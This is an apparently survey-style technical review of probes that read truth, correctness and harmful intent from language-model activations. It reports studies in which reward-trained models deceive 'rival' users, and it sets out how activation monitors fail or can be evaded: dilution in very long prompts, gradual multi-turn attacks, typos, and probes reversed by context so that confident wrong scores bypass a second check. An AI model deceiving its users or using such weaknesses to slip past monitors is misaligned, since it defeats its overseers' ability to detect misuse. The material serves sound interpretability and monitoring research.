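Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how a passage of evidence changes what they call a truth vector. They gave a model a statement and instructed it to continue by either supporting or refuting the statement. For a true statement, the supporting continuation counts as true, and for a false one, the refuting continuation does. The vector is the difference between the activations at the last token of the two prompts:

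v = a(true continuation) − a(false continuation).

They computed v with a passage in the prompt (v_c) and without one (v_nc), and compared the two:

θ = arccos[(v_c · v_nc) / (|v_c| |v_nc|)]

relative magnitude = |v_c|² / |v_nc|².

In the two-number example, the rotation gives θ = 120° and a relative magnitude of 1. Shrinking gives θ = 0° and a relative magnitude of 1/16. Both shifts give 0° and 1, the same as no movement, because the subtraction removes anything the two activations share. This method can therefore detect rotation and changes of length but neither kind of shift.

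The team tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B on eight sets of statements, including fact-checks, film plots and legal bills. In all four models, the two vectors were nearly orthogonal in early layers and then became more aligned, though θ never reached zero. In Llama and Mistral, θ began to fall around layer 9 and was lowest near layer 15. In Qwen and SmolLM, it stayed high until layers 14–16 and was lowest at layers 20–25. θ then mostly levelled off, but for conflicting evidence and political fact-checks it rose again in every model except SmolLM.

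The team's probes did poorly in early layers, so there may have been no truth direction there yet for context to rotate. Two unrelated vectors with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal, so the high angles in those layers are not evidence of rotation.

One dataset came in two versions, one with evidence that agreed with what a model would be expected to know and one with evidence that conflicted with it. Conflicting evidence consistently rotated the vector by a larger angle. For each kind of evidence, the table shows the relative magnitude and how much further the vector rotated at the last layer than it did with random Wikipedia text of the same length.

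| Model | Extra angle: conflicting / agreeing | Relative magnitude: conflicting / agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.1° / −7.0° | 1.20 / 1.34 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 16.2° / 4.9° | 0.98 / 1.02 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.5° / −7.9° | 0.98 / 1.06 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.9° / 1.7° | 1.26 / 1.16 |

The negative figures mean that random text rotated the vector further than the evidence did. Across all eight sets, the relative magnitude at the last layer ranged from 0.85 to 1.34. In 20 of 32 cases it was significantly above 1, so context tended to lengthen the vector slightly. Because the formula squares the lengths, a value of 1.20 means the vector became about 10% longer.

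A more basic problem is that these figures may have little to do with truth. The prompt tells the model which side to take, so v is also the difference between an instruction to support and an instruction to refute. Swapping the true and false labels on any or all of the statements would reverse both v_c and v_nc for those statements, leaving the angle and the relative magnitude unchanged. The measurements show that evidence changes how a model represents an instruction to support or refute a statement, and conflicting evidence could plausibly do that without changing how the model represents the facts.

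The team also trained ordinary probes on activations from many statements, and their accuracy often peaked in the middle layers. The activations therefore probably contained some information about truth, but the angles don't come from these probes. The results also exclude every statement for which the model did not follow all four prompts. With evidence present, Llama complied only 51% of the time for the conflicting version and 41% for the agreeing one. The angle θ correlated only weakly with changes in the output probabilities of "True" and "False", so a large rotation did not reliably indicate a large change in those probabilities.

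### A question and an answer cue

A team at Boston University used ordinary truth probes in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained one set on bare statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." and another on the same statements placed between the question "Is the following correct?" and the cue "Answer:".

The cosine similarity between the two sets of probes was low in early and middle layers, and close to zero for simple statements about cities. It was higher in the last layers for arithmetic and for statements that require counting. By contrast, probes trained with four differently worded questions pointed in similar directions.

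When the team applied the bare-statement probes to the prompts with the question, the results varied by task:

- For single facts about cities, AUROC dropped sharply at some layers but not at others.
- For counting statements, such as how many cities on a list are in Germany, there was a large drop throughout.
- For arithmetic, the drop was smaller. It was largest at layer 12 for one-step sums, where the probe's AUROC was only about 0.65 even on its own kind of prompt.

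A frozen probe can still work when the cosine is low. If true answers lay at (2, 2) and false ones at (−2, −2), a probe that used only the first number and one that used only the second would be orthogonal, but both would separate the answers perfectly. This may be why probes for simple facts still transferred at some layers. The cosine between two trained probes can therefore exaggerate how far the activations have rotated.

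The question also brought the directions for different tasks closer together. At layer 25, probes trained on two-step sums transferred only weakly to statements about cities when the prompts were bare, but they reached an average AUROC of 0.96 when both prompts included a question. For one-step sums, the average rose from 0.96 to 1.0.

The control prompts suggest that the word "Answer" caused much of the effect. When the prompt included the question but not that word, the probes pointed in nearly the same direction as the bare-statement probes. Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop made little difference. Two other prompts ended in "Answer:" but began with "Green table running bright." or "Read the following sentence." instead of a question. Their probe directions had low similarity to the bare-statement ones, although the change was smaller than with a real question, and neither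 prompt improved transfer between tasks. The team did not test "Answer:" on its own.

A cue can affect output confidence too. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), the model's average probability for the same answers rose from 0.149 to 0.732 when the answers followed the cue "Guess:". AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so the cue also changed the ranking of the answers by confidence.

Few-shot prompts usually end with a cue of this kind, so an experiment that compares them with bare statements adds both demonstrations and a cue. Any rotation might come from the cue. The version without demonstrations should end with the same cue.

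The wording of the statement itself can invert a probe. At layers 4–10, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." had an AUROC near 0 on statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." The direction they found mostly reflected truth combined with whether the sentence contained "not". At layer 7, this mixed direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, while a general direction that worked for both kinds of sentence explained about 10%. The two were about equal at layer 12, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more. The truth probes in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* were also at layer 12 of the base version of this model, so they may have partly detected the mixed direction.

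### Demonstrations and the shot vector

Among these studies, only *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of few-shot demonstrations. It concerns the layout of a hidden map, not truth. The prompt lists fruit names from a random walk on a grid, so each fruit is next to the previous one on the grid. It then gives a few pairs that show a move of two steps to the right, and the model has to make the same move from another fruit. Each demonstration is a complete puzzle of this kind with its answer, with the fruits in different places each time.

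Accuracy rose as demonstrations were added, up to 32, in the base Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Part of the gain came from elimination, because on a 4 × 4 grid the example pairs and the question leave only three of the 16 fruits as possible answers.

To find the map inside the network, the team trained probes that give each fruit a position z, usually two numbers, and predict whether two fruits u and v are neighbours:

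p(neighbours) = sigmoid(β − |z_u − z_v|²),

where β is a learned constant. They always read the activations from the final puzzle, which stayed the same as they added demonstrations. The table shows the average results of five runs for the smallest model on the 4 × 4 grid. Overlap is the average squared cosine of the angles between the two planes that the probes use, so it is 1 for identical planes and 0 for orthogonal ones.

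| Layer (of 36) | AUROC at 16 shots, refitted probe | AUROC at 16 shots, zero-shot probe | Overlap, 0 and 16 shots | Overlap, 16 and 32 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.689 | 0.647 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.765 | 0.711 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| 36 | 0.740 | 0.656 | 0.19 | 0.88 |

With no demonstrations, the refitted probes had AUROCs of 0.702, 0.779 and 0.761, and they did almost as well with 16. The distances between fruits also kept nearly the same proportions. The network therefore arranged the fruits similarly in both cases, but in a different plane, especially in late layers. The frozen probe became less accurate, but its predictions did not reverse.

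According to *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), a rotation figure means little without knowing how closely two independent estimates of the same direction would agree. As a rough check, the last column shows that probes trained separately at 16 and 32 shots had overlaps of 0.83 or more, so estimation error alone is unlikely to explain an overlap of 0.19. It also shows that most of the rotation had happened by the 16th demonstration. A probe trained at 16 shots lost almost no performance when tested at 32, with an AUROC of 0.742 at the last layer.

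The team also averaged the change in the fruits' activations from zero-shot to few-shot prompts and called the result the shot vector. It was nearly orthogonal to the map's plane, but this would be expected by chance, because a random vector in this model's 2,560-dimensional activation space typically makes an angle of about 88° with a given plane. The shot vector also can't explain why the frozen probe got worse. The probe uses only differences between positions, and a shift that moves every fruit equally leaves those differences unchanged. The drop in performance must come from other changes, such as the rotation of the plane.

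The models also relied on the map more after demonstrations. Matsutani and colleagues repeatedly removed the directions encoding the map and compared the damage with the damage from removing random directions. In all 15 combinations of model and grid, removing the map did relatively more harm with 16 demonstrations than with none, and the difference was significant in 12. Probes could still partly recover the map after the removal, so these results may understate how much the models used it.

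### Which movements the evidence supports

The table summarizes what each experiment could detect.

| Study | Change to the prompt | Shifts | Change of length | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksandrov and colleagues | Padding or optimized prompts | Large common shift, not divided into sideways and along the probe | Not measured separately | Possible, since frozen probes failed and refitted ones worked |
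| Adarsh and colleagues | Passage of evidence | Not detectable | Usually slight lengthening | Yes, but perhaps of the instructed answer |
| *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* | Question and answer cue | Not measured | Not measured | Yes, with uneven effects on transfer |
| Matsutani and colleagues | Correct demonstrations | Sideways shift | Not measured | Yes, without inversion |

None of these studies applied a truth probe while changing the correctness, order or choice of demonstrations, and none tested a correctness probe. Matsutani and colleagues replaced the answers in their demonstrations with random fruit names, which lowered accuracy substantially, but they did not report probe results for those prompts. The results in the table come from models with at most 14 billion parameters.

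Four averages would be enough to measure all the movements for a truth probe: the average activations for true and false answers, each with and without the demonstrations. Let m be the midpoint between the true and false averages, d the difference between them, and w the probe's direction scaled to length 1. With primes for the values after the demonstrations, the four movements are:

- shift along the probe = w · (m′ − m)
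- sideways shift = the part of m′ − m that is orthogonal to w
- change of length = |d′| / |d|
- rotation = the angle between d and d′.

If w · d′ is negative, the probe scores false answers above true ones on average. This happened in some of the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues tested. Their plots of the scores show movement along w but not how far d rotated. Comparing the same four averages across mislabelled demonstrations, correct demonstrations and irrelevant text of equal length would show how much of each movement comes from the wrong labels.

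## Controlled tests of what a probe measures

A reversed reading is hard to interpret because the probe may never have measured truth. If developers train a truth probe only on prompts that call for truthful answers, every answer labelled "true" is also the answer the prompt calls for. The developers then can't tell from this data, or from more data of the same kind, whether the probe has learned to detect true answers or the answers the prompt calls for.

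Suppose the residual-stream vector had only two numbers. The first is +a for a true statement and −a for a false one. The second is +b if the expected answer to the prompt is "true" and −b if it is "false". In the training data the two signs always match, so a standard linear probe gives each number a weight proportional to its size, w = (a, b). If the expected answer to a new prompt is the opposite of the truth, the second number changes sign, and the score of a true statement changes from a² + b² to a² − b².

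| Truth signal, a | Expected-answer signal, b | Score of a true statement in training | Score when the prompt calls for false answers | AUROC on the new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | −3 | 0 |

False statements get the same scores with the opposite sign. Both probes separate true from false statements perfectly in training. In the lower row, the first number still encodes whether a statement is true, but the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

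### An ally and a rival

Jayabahu built a game that separates the two labels. The system prompt contains a secret, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters. The letters and their meanings change from trial to trial, so a probe can't succeed by detecting a particular letter. Matched trials differ in a single word.

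| | "I am your ally" | "I am your rival" |
|---|---|---|
| Secret value | 1 | 1 |
| Answer the game calls for | 1 | 0 |
| Letter, if L means 0 and K means 1 | K | L |

The probes are logistic regressions that read the last token of the prompt, before the model answers, and predict the secret value. On ally trials, the secret value and the answer called for are the same, so training a probe on either label gives the same weights and the same scores. On rival trials, each label is the opposite of the other. AUROC is the chance that a random 1 scores above a random 0. Swapping the labels turns it into the chance that a random 0 scores above a random 1, and these two chances add up to one if ties count as half. For a probe trained on ally trials and tested on rival trials, therefore,

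AUROC for the answer called for = 1 − AUROC for the secret value.

This follows from arithmetic and holds for any model, so a very bad truth probe in this game is always a very good detector of the answer called for.

In the main experiment, reinforcement learning rewarded Gemma-2-9B for telling allies the truth and rivals a falsehood, until it deceived rivals on every test trial. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of trial, using the same activations, scored 1.000 in all three runs. A linear probe could therefore still read the secret perfectly, although someone with only the first probe might have concluded that the training had erased it or taught the model to hide it.

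The table gives results for several models.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on ally trials | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, told to deceive rivals | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained, one fixed answer | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
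| Mistral-7B, reward-trained, one fixed answer | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The models in the last two rows learned to give every rival the same value, which is false about half the time. Their probes had the same kind of training data as the other probes but did not invert, so the inversion must also depend on what the network computes. These two models may never have computed the opposite of the secret, which would have left the probe no strong second signal to pick up.

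The inversion appeared only in later layers. In one Gemma run, the AUROC of the ally-trained probe had fallen to 0.354 by layer 26 of 42 and was 0.008 at layer 27. This would fit a signal for the upcoming answer that grows as the network computes its output.

### Refitting can mislead too

Refitting a probe only on truthful examples from a new context creates the same ambiguity. Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B with 15 differently worded instructions about deceiving rivals, in a simpler version of the game where the answer is a digit. The model's weights did not change. Probes refitted on the ally trials for each instruction had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials. A single frozen probe, trained under one reference instruction, had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14.

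The gap was largest under the most forceful instruction, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so the usual validation would not have revealed a problem with either. The model's behaviour doesn't explain the refitted probe's low score, because the model deceived rivals about as often under another instruction (80.3% of the time, compared with 80.5%), and there the refitted probe scored 0.998.

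A frozen probe can do worse than a refitted one. Jayabahu applied probes trained on stated secrets to a task where the model had to infer the secret. Their AUROC fell as low as 0.282 in one model, where refitted probes reached 1.000. Those refitted probes had trained on both ally and rival trials.

### What the game leaves open

The most serious limit is that the prompt states the secret, so a probe applied at the end of the prompt may be detecting a retained copy of the input. This is much easier than detecting a fact the model has to recall or work out.

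The inferred version of the task, in which the model must work out the secret, partly addresses this. For example, one prompt says that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that a flag is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. In a Gemma model told to deceive rivals, a probe trained on both kinds of trial was at chance through layer 16 and later rose to 1.000. In the reward-trained model, by contrast, a stated secret was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe detected a result the network had computed. However, none of the models reliably deceived rivals about an inferred secret, so this version of the task has no counterpart to the main result.

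The comparison between the two probes is also uneven. The probe trained on both kinds of trial had 700 examples and the other had about 350, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. The larger set also included deceptive trials labelled with the true value. Developers wouldn't have such examples for a model that has never been caught deceiving.

A probe can decode information that the model doesn't use. Jayabahu tested for this by steering, which means pushing the model's activations along a probe's direction. In the reward-trained Gemma, steering with the better probe made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a model told to deceive, on rival trials where the secret was 1, steering with the better probe moved the share of truthful answers only between 37% and 52%. Steering with the ally-trained probe, which was worse at detecting truth, moved it between 16% and 93%. But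 every trial got the same push regardless of the secret, so the effect may be a general bias towards one answer.

### Applying the argument to mislabelled demonstrations

These experiments did not use few-shot prompts, so what follows is an inference. When a truth probe is trained on bare questions, or on prompts with correct demonstrations, the true answer is always the expected one. Demonstrations with swapped labels make the false answer the expected one, as the word "rival" does in the game. If the probe had learned to detect the expected answer, its output would invert even if the model's representation of the facts had not changed.

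This is an alternative explanation for reversed readings, but it does not show that any particular reversal happened this way. An experiment could test its predictions about AUROC.

| Demonstrations | If the probe detects truth | If the probe detects the expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Swapped labels, followed by the model | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| Many random labels | Near 1 | Falls towards 0.5 |

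The last row assumes that the model stops predicting that answers will be truthful after enough random labels, as in the Bayesian example. A shift or rotation of the activations could also lower a frozen probe's score, so a low score alone wouldn't confirm this explanation.

Training a probe on both kinds of prompt rules out only the interpretations of its output that those prompts can distinguish. This may be why the probe that Lampinen and colleagues trained on opposite-day prompts still failed in later conversations.

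Von Klinski and colleagues give the closest direct evidence. Besides the scoring game in which wrong examples made false answers more probable, they built two tests in which truth conflicts with a character's belief or a required format. In the first, the prompt describes a character who privately believes a falsehood, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, and may or may not say so. In the second, only the wrong answer follows the format the prompt asks for. For 7 + 6 with square brackets required, the choices are "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

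| Training data for the probe | Wrong examples | Private belief | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
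| Chat statements, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the first column, four of the six probes scored almost perfectly, perhaps helped by the correct answers stated in the prompt. If all six had simply learned to detect the more probable answer, their scores there would be near 0. In the format test, five of the six ranked wrong answers above correct ones. These included the probe trained on plain statements, even though its training data contained no instructions to follow or break.

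The team's own probe, in the last row, was trained on data that already separated truth from obedience, so its perfect scores are unsurprising. Passing these tests also doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests but scored 0.171 when the prompt gave the model a character with false beliefs.

### Right answers and endorsed answers

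Correctness probes have a similar problem, because a model usually endorses its right answers and rejects its wrong ones. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models with 7 to 14 billion weights answer mathematics problems and questions about film actors, then judge in a separate prompt whether each answer was correct. To separate correctness from the model's judgement, Lu compared wrong answers that the model confidently endorsed with right answers that it confidently rejected.

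Lu subtracted the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right ones in one subject, and used the difference to score answers in the other. The activations came from the end of each answer, before the request to judge it. In all eight combinations of model and subject, this correctness direction tended to score wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected, with a probability between 0.567 and 0.874 for a random pair.

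Lu then computed a separate direction for each label. The self-judgement direction predicted endorsement in the other subject in all eight cases, with AUROCs of 0.572–0.928. The correctness direction scored below chance in all eight, at 0.167–0.441. The models may still have a separate signal for correctness. If the two directions overlap and the self-judgement signal is stronger, it will outweigh the correctness signal on these examples, where the two conflict. Lu also selected confident disagreements for the test, so it does not measure how often a correctness probe fails in ordinary use.

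Examples in a few-shot prompt could make a model endorse more of its answers without making more of them right. A correctness probe's scores could then rise because the model endorses more answers, even though its accuracy hasn't improved.

### The older objection and a reply

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, had already argued that a truth probe may detect some other property that coincides with truth in its training data. They trained probes on simple statements using the language model LLaMA 30B. The probes were 81–83% accurate on new scientific facts but only 37–41% accurate on negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." When they added the facts in their original form and negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%.

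More varied data can rule out some properties that a probe might measure instead of truth, but Levinstein and Herrmann list others that would be hard to rule out, such as "true and commonly believed" or "true and easily verified online". Researchers need statements they can label with certainty, and these tend to be well known and easy to check.

CCS, which trains probes without truth labels, has the same problem. It requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to one. But a probe can meet this requirement by giving the statement the probability that it is true and commonly believed, and the negation the probability that the statement is false or not commonly believed. In one test, CCS probes were 50–57% accurate and usually met the requirement by detecting which sentence contained the negation.

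Even an accurate probe might not reveal what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor can forecast well by reversing the uncle's advice, but those forecasts aren't the uncle's beliefs. They adopt three conditions for calling an internal pattern a representation of truth: it carries information about truth, the model uses it, and it can be wrong. Most probe experiments test only the first. The steering experiments in the ally and rival game try to test the second, and they give little evidence that the model uses the most accurate direction.

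*Probing the Geometry of Truth* argues in response that weaker models, not the probes, cause the failure on negation. The team trained its probes on positive statements and tested them on negated statements about the same six topics. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five for Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six for its instruction-tuned version. The same kinds of probe did better on more capable models, so their success clearly depends on the model.

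This only partly answers the objection. The team counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a very low bar. Levinstein and Herrmann also probed only late layers (52 to 60 of 60), while the reply used layers nearer the middle, so some of the difference in results may come from layer depth. Most importantly, a probe for "commonly believed" would also pass the negation test, since few people believe that the earth doesn't orbit the sun. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* acknowledges that its probes probably detect an overlap between fact and widely accepted belief.

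### Recall without truth

A strong association can also lead a model to a wrong answer. Barack Obama's name often appears with Chicago, which helps a model say where he studied or worked but can lead it to say he was born there. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether internal signals can detect such errors.

The researchers gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 unfinished sentences about people, places and other subjects. To find out how much each wrong answer depended on the subject, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They counted an error as associated with the subject if the change was larger than the average for right answers. Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 other errors. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each kind of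 error from right answers.

| Signal | Llama: associated / other errors | Mistral: associated / other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 / 0.93 | 0.63 / 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 / 0.86 | 0.46 / 0.89 |

The probe was good at detecting when the model had nothing to recall, but much worse at detecting when it had recalled the wrong thing. The same difference appeared when the team trained Llama to decline questions it would get wrong. Llama then declined only 33% of new questions that led to associated errors, compared with 82% of those that led to other errors.

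The method guarantees some of this contrast because it sorts errors by how strongly they depend on the subject, and a probe that detects this dependence will do better on one group. The last-token probe also read only the final layer, and a middle layer might have done better. But 0.69 is still above chance, so the activations held some information that separates true from false recall. The title's claim that internal states "mainly" reflect recall is therefore reasonable.

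Mislabelled examples in the prompt could expose this weakness. A model might correctly recall that the Nile flows through Africa, then write "false" to match the mislabelled examples. A correctness probe that had learned to detect successful recall would give that wrong answer a high score.

### What activations add to output signals

A probe can be useful for monitoring even if it doesn't measure only truth, as long as it improves on signals that are easier to obtain. Most studies report how well a probe performs alone, often against a simple baseline. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) instead measured how much adding a probe raised the AUROC of a strong detector built from information outside the network: the question, the answer, its length and format, token probabilities, and agreement between repeated samples.

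In one task, models had to give the catalogue identifiers of computer attack techniques and software weaknesses. An answer counted as an error if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. The other task was a multiple-choice test on cybersecurity.

| Task and model | Output-based detector | Probe alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.978 | 0.993 | 0.004 |
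| Identifiers, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

All four gains were statistically significant, but they were smaller than one might expect from the probes' own scores. There was little room to improve on the identifier task, where the identifier's text alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen, presumably because invented identifiers look different or recur. Qwen's gain on this task was only 0.002 with the standard probe, and 0.004 after the team turned each identifier into a separate statement for the probe to judge.

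The multiple-choice results are more favourable to probes. In both models, the probe alone slightly outperformed the full output-based detector. The probe also doesn't need repeated samples, so choosing it could save compute even where combining the two adds little.

Li and colleagues trained and tested their detectors on the same kinds of prompt, without misleading context. Mislabelled demonstrations or false passages can make output signals indicate high confidence in wrong answers. A probe that stayed accurate would then add far more than 0.039, but one whose reading flipped with the answer would make the combined detector worse.

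## Evidence on activation monitors in use

Companies already run activation monitors on live traffic, mostly to catch misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a probe that screens all traffic and passes anything it flags to a separate language model. The combined results from the probe and that model determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic uses the same two stages for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1. Both systems screen for requests for help with cyberattacks. Google runs similar probes on Gemini.

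Developers also want probes for agents, which are models that act by calling tools such as search engines. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) lists prompt injection, unsafe intent and policy violations as targets for these probes. Anthropic has also monitored activations on transcripts from reinforcement learning, before a model reaches users.

Monitors for reliability are closer to correctness probes, but there is less evidence on how they perform in use. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B failed to call a tool on 34.2% of the steps that required one, and a probe flagged about three quarters of these failures. The test data came from the same collection as the training data, which made the test easier.

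Several people and systems can write into the context that such a monitor reads.

| Source of the text | How it gets into the context | What it might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Messages, worked examples, pasted chat histories | Typos, mislabelled demonstrations, a role for the model to play |
| Authors of web pages and documents | Search and retrieval | False passages, hidden instructions |
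| Tools | Program output, error messages, files | Very long irrelevant text |
| The model | Its earlier replies and reasoning | Its own mistakes, claims made in a role |

Ordinary text from any of these sources might accidentally degrade a monitor. Misleading text might degrade it by changing what the model represents as true or expected, and an adversary might write text to degrade it deliberately. The evidence is strongest for ordinary text.

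### Long and multi-turn prompts in Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task is difficult because defenders ask similar questions, for example about how a past breach worked. The training data included short prompts and conversations but no long prompts. The long harmless prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens, most of them copied from code repositories.

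These probes have to combine scores from many tokens to classify a prompt. Suppose a probe averages the scores and flags the prompt if the average is above 0. A malicious request has 100 tokens that each score 5, and every other token in the prompt scores −1. With 100 other tokens, the average is 2, so the probe flags the prompt. With 900,000 others, the average is −0.999, and the probe misses the request.

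Taking the highest score instead of the average would catch it, but longer prompts would then cause more false alarms. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the cut-off, a harmless prompt sets off the alarm 0.1% of the time at 1,000 tokens and 59% of the time at 900,000.

The team's preferred design computes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest of these averages. The table compares it with other monitors, including an attention probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily. The last column gives a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack.

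| Monitor | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | Missed attacks, multi-turn | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.4% |
| Attention probe, highest scores only | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 21.9% |
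| Highest ten-token average | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.0% |

The simplest probe caught 86% of short attacks but missed almost every long one. The ten-token design mostly solved this without training on long prompts, which would have raised training costs 22-fold.

The preferred probe missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, which begin harmlessly and gradually become malicious, even though its training data included such conversations. The probe that used only the highest scores missed few attacks, but it also flagged 70% of harmless conversations about security.

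We can't tell from these error rates whether a long prompt destroys the signal or only shifts the scores. The team set each probe's cut-off on separate, short prompts. On long prompts, the ordinary attention probe raised no false alarms and missed most attacks, which is what a downward shift in every score would produce. If the scores did shift, a new cut-off might have recovered much of the loss. These results contradict the paper's explanation that the attention probe struggled because it raised too many alarms on long prompts.

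Kramár and colleagues also list prompts with hundreds of harmful demonstrations among the changes their probes should withstand. These prompts are the closest their work comes to few-shot prompting, but the main results include no separate figure for them.

### Adding a second monitor

Even a good probe produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If 100 of a million requests are attacks, a probe that catches 97% of attacks with a 1% false-alarm rate will flag 97 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. Blocking every flagged request would be unacceptable, but a monitor that uses more compute could check each one.

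Kramár and colleagues tested a version with two cut-offs. The system allows a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower cut-off, blocks it if the score is above the upper one, and sends it to a language model if the score is in between. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as that model, the system had a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

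A second monitor helps only with the cases that the first one sends it. In the Gemini design, the language model doesn't receive cases that the probe scores confidently, even when the score is wrong. In Anthropic's design, it doesn't receive traffic that the probe fails to flag. This is a serious weakness if context can reverse a probe. For example, if the cut-offs were 0.2 and 0.8 and a reversed truth probe gave a false answer a score of 0.95, the system would approve the answer without a second check.

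Sending a random sample of confident cases to the second monitor would help developers detect the problem, though it would catch few individual errors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes another arrangement, which combines linear probes with external classifiers, so the verdict doesn't depend on the probe alone. Anthropic still does not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust.

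### Typos and unfamiliar data

Very small changes to a prompt can matter if a probe reads only one token. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate malicious from harmless requests, using data from 29 public datasets. The probe read the last token of the user's message. The team then made an average of 3.3 small edits per message, such as swapping a letter for one on a neighbouring key or replacing a question mark with a full stop.

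With the cut-off set for 1% false alarms, the share of malicious messages that the probe caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so it would miss 146 in every 1,000 instead of 26. The AUROC, which measures how well the probe ranks malicious messages above harmless ones, fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. Someone who looked only at the AUROC would have seen almost no problem.

How much a typo lowers a probe's catch rate depends on where the typo is. In three models, a typo rotated the activation at its own token by 43–56° on average. About ten tokens later, the effect was less than 15% of its original size. Probes that read more tokens were therefore much less sensitive to edits near the end of the message, but this did not always hold for typos throughout the message. The table gives the change in catch rate in percentage points.

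| What the probe reads | A few edits, mostly near the end | A typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Small network, averaged over the message | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention over the message | −0.5 | −3.8 |

Averaging over the whole message gave the best result in one test and the worst in the other, so a developer who relied on a single robustness test could choose the wrong design.

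David and colleagues tried two remedies that keep the single-token probe. Training it on messages with random typos reduced the loss from 12.0 to 3.7 points. The other remedy was to add a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the message, and to train and read the probe at the end of that text. This reduced the loss to 0.6 points. The system then discards the added text, so it doesn't affect the reply. *Prompted to Discriminate* cites earlier work in which an added instruction also made safety probes more accurate on unfamiliar data.

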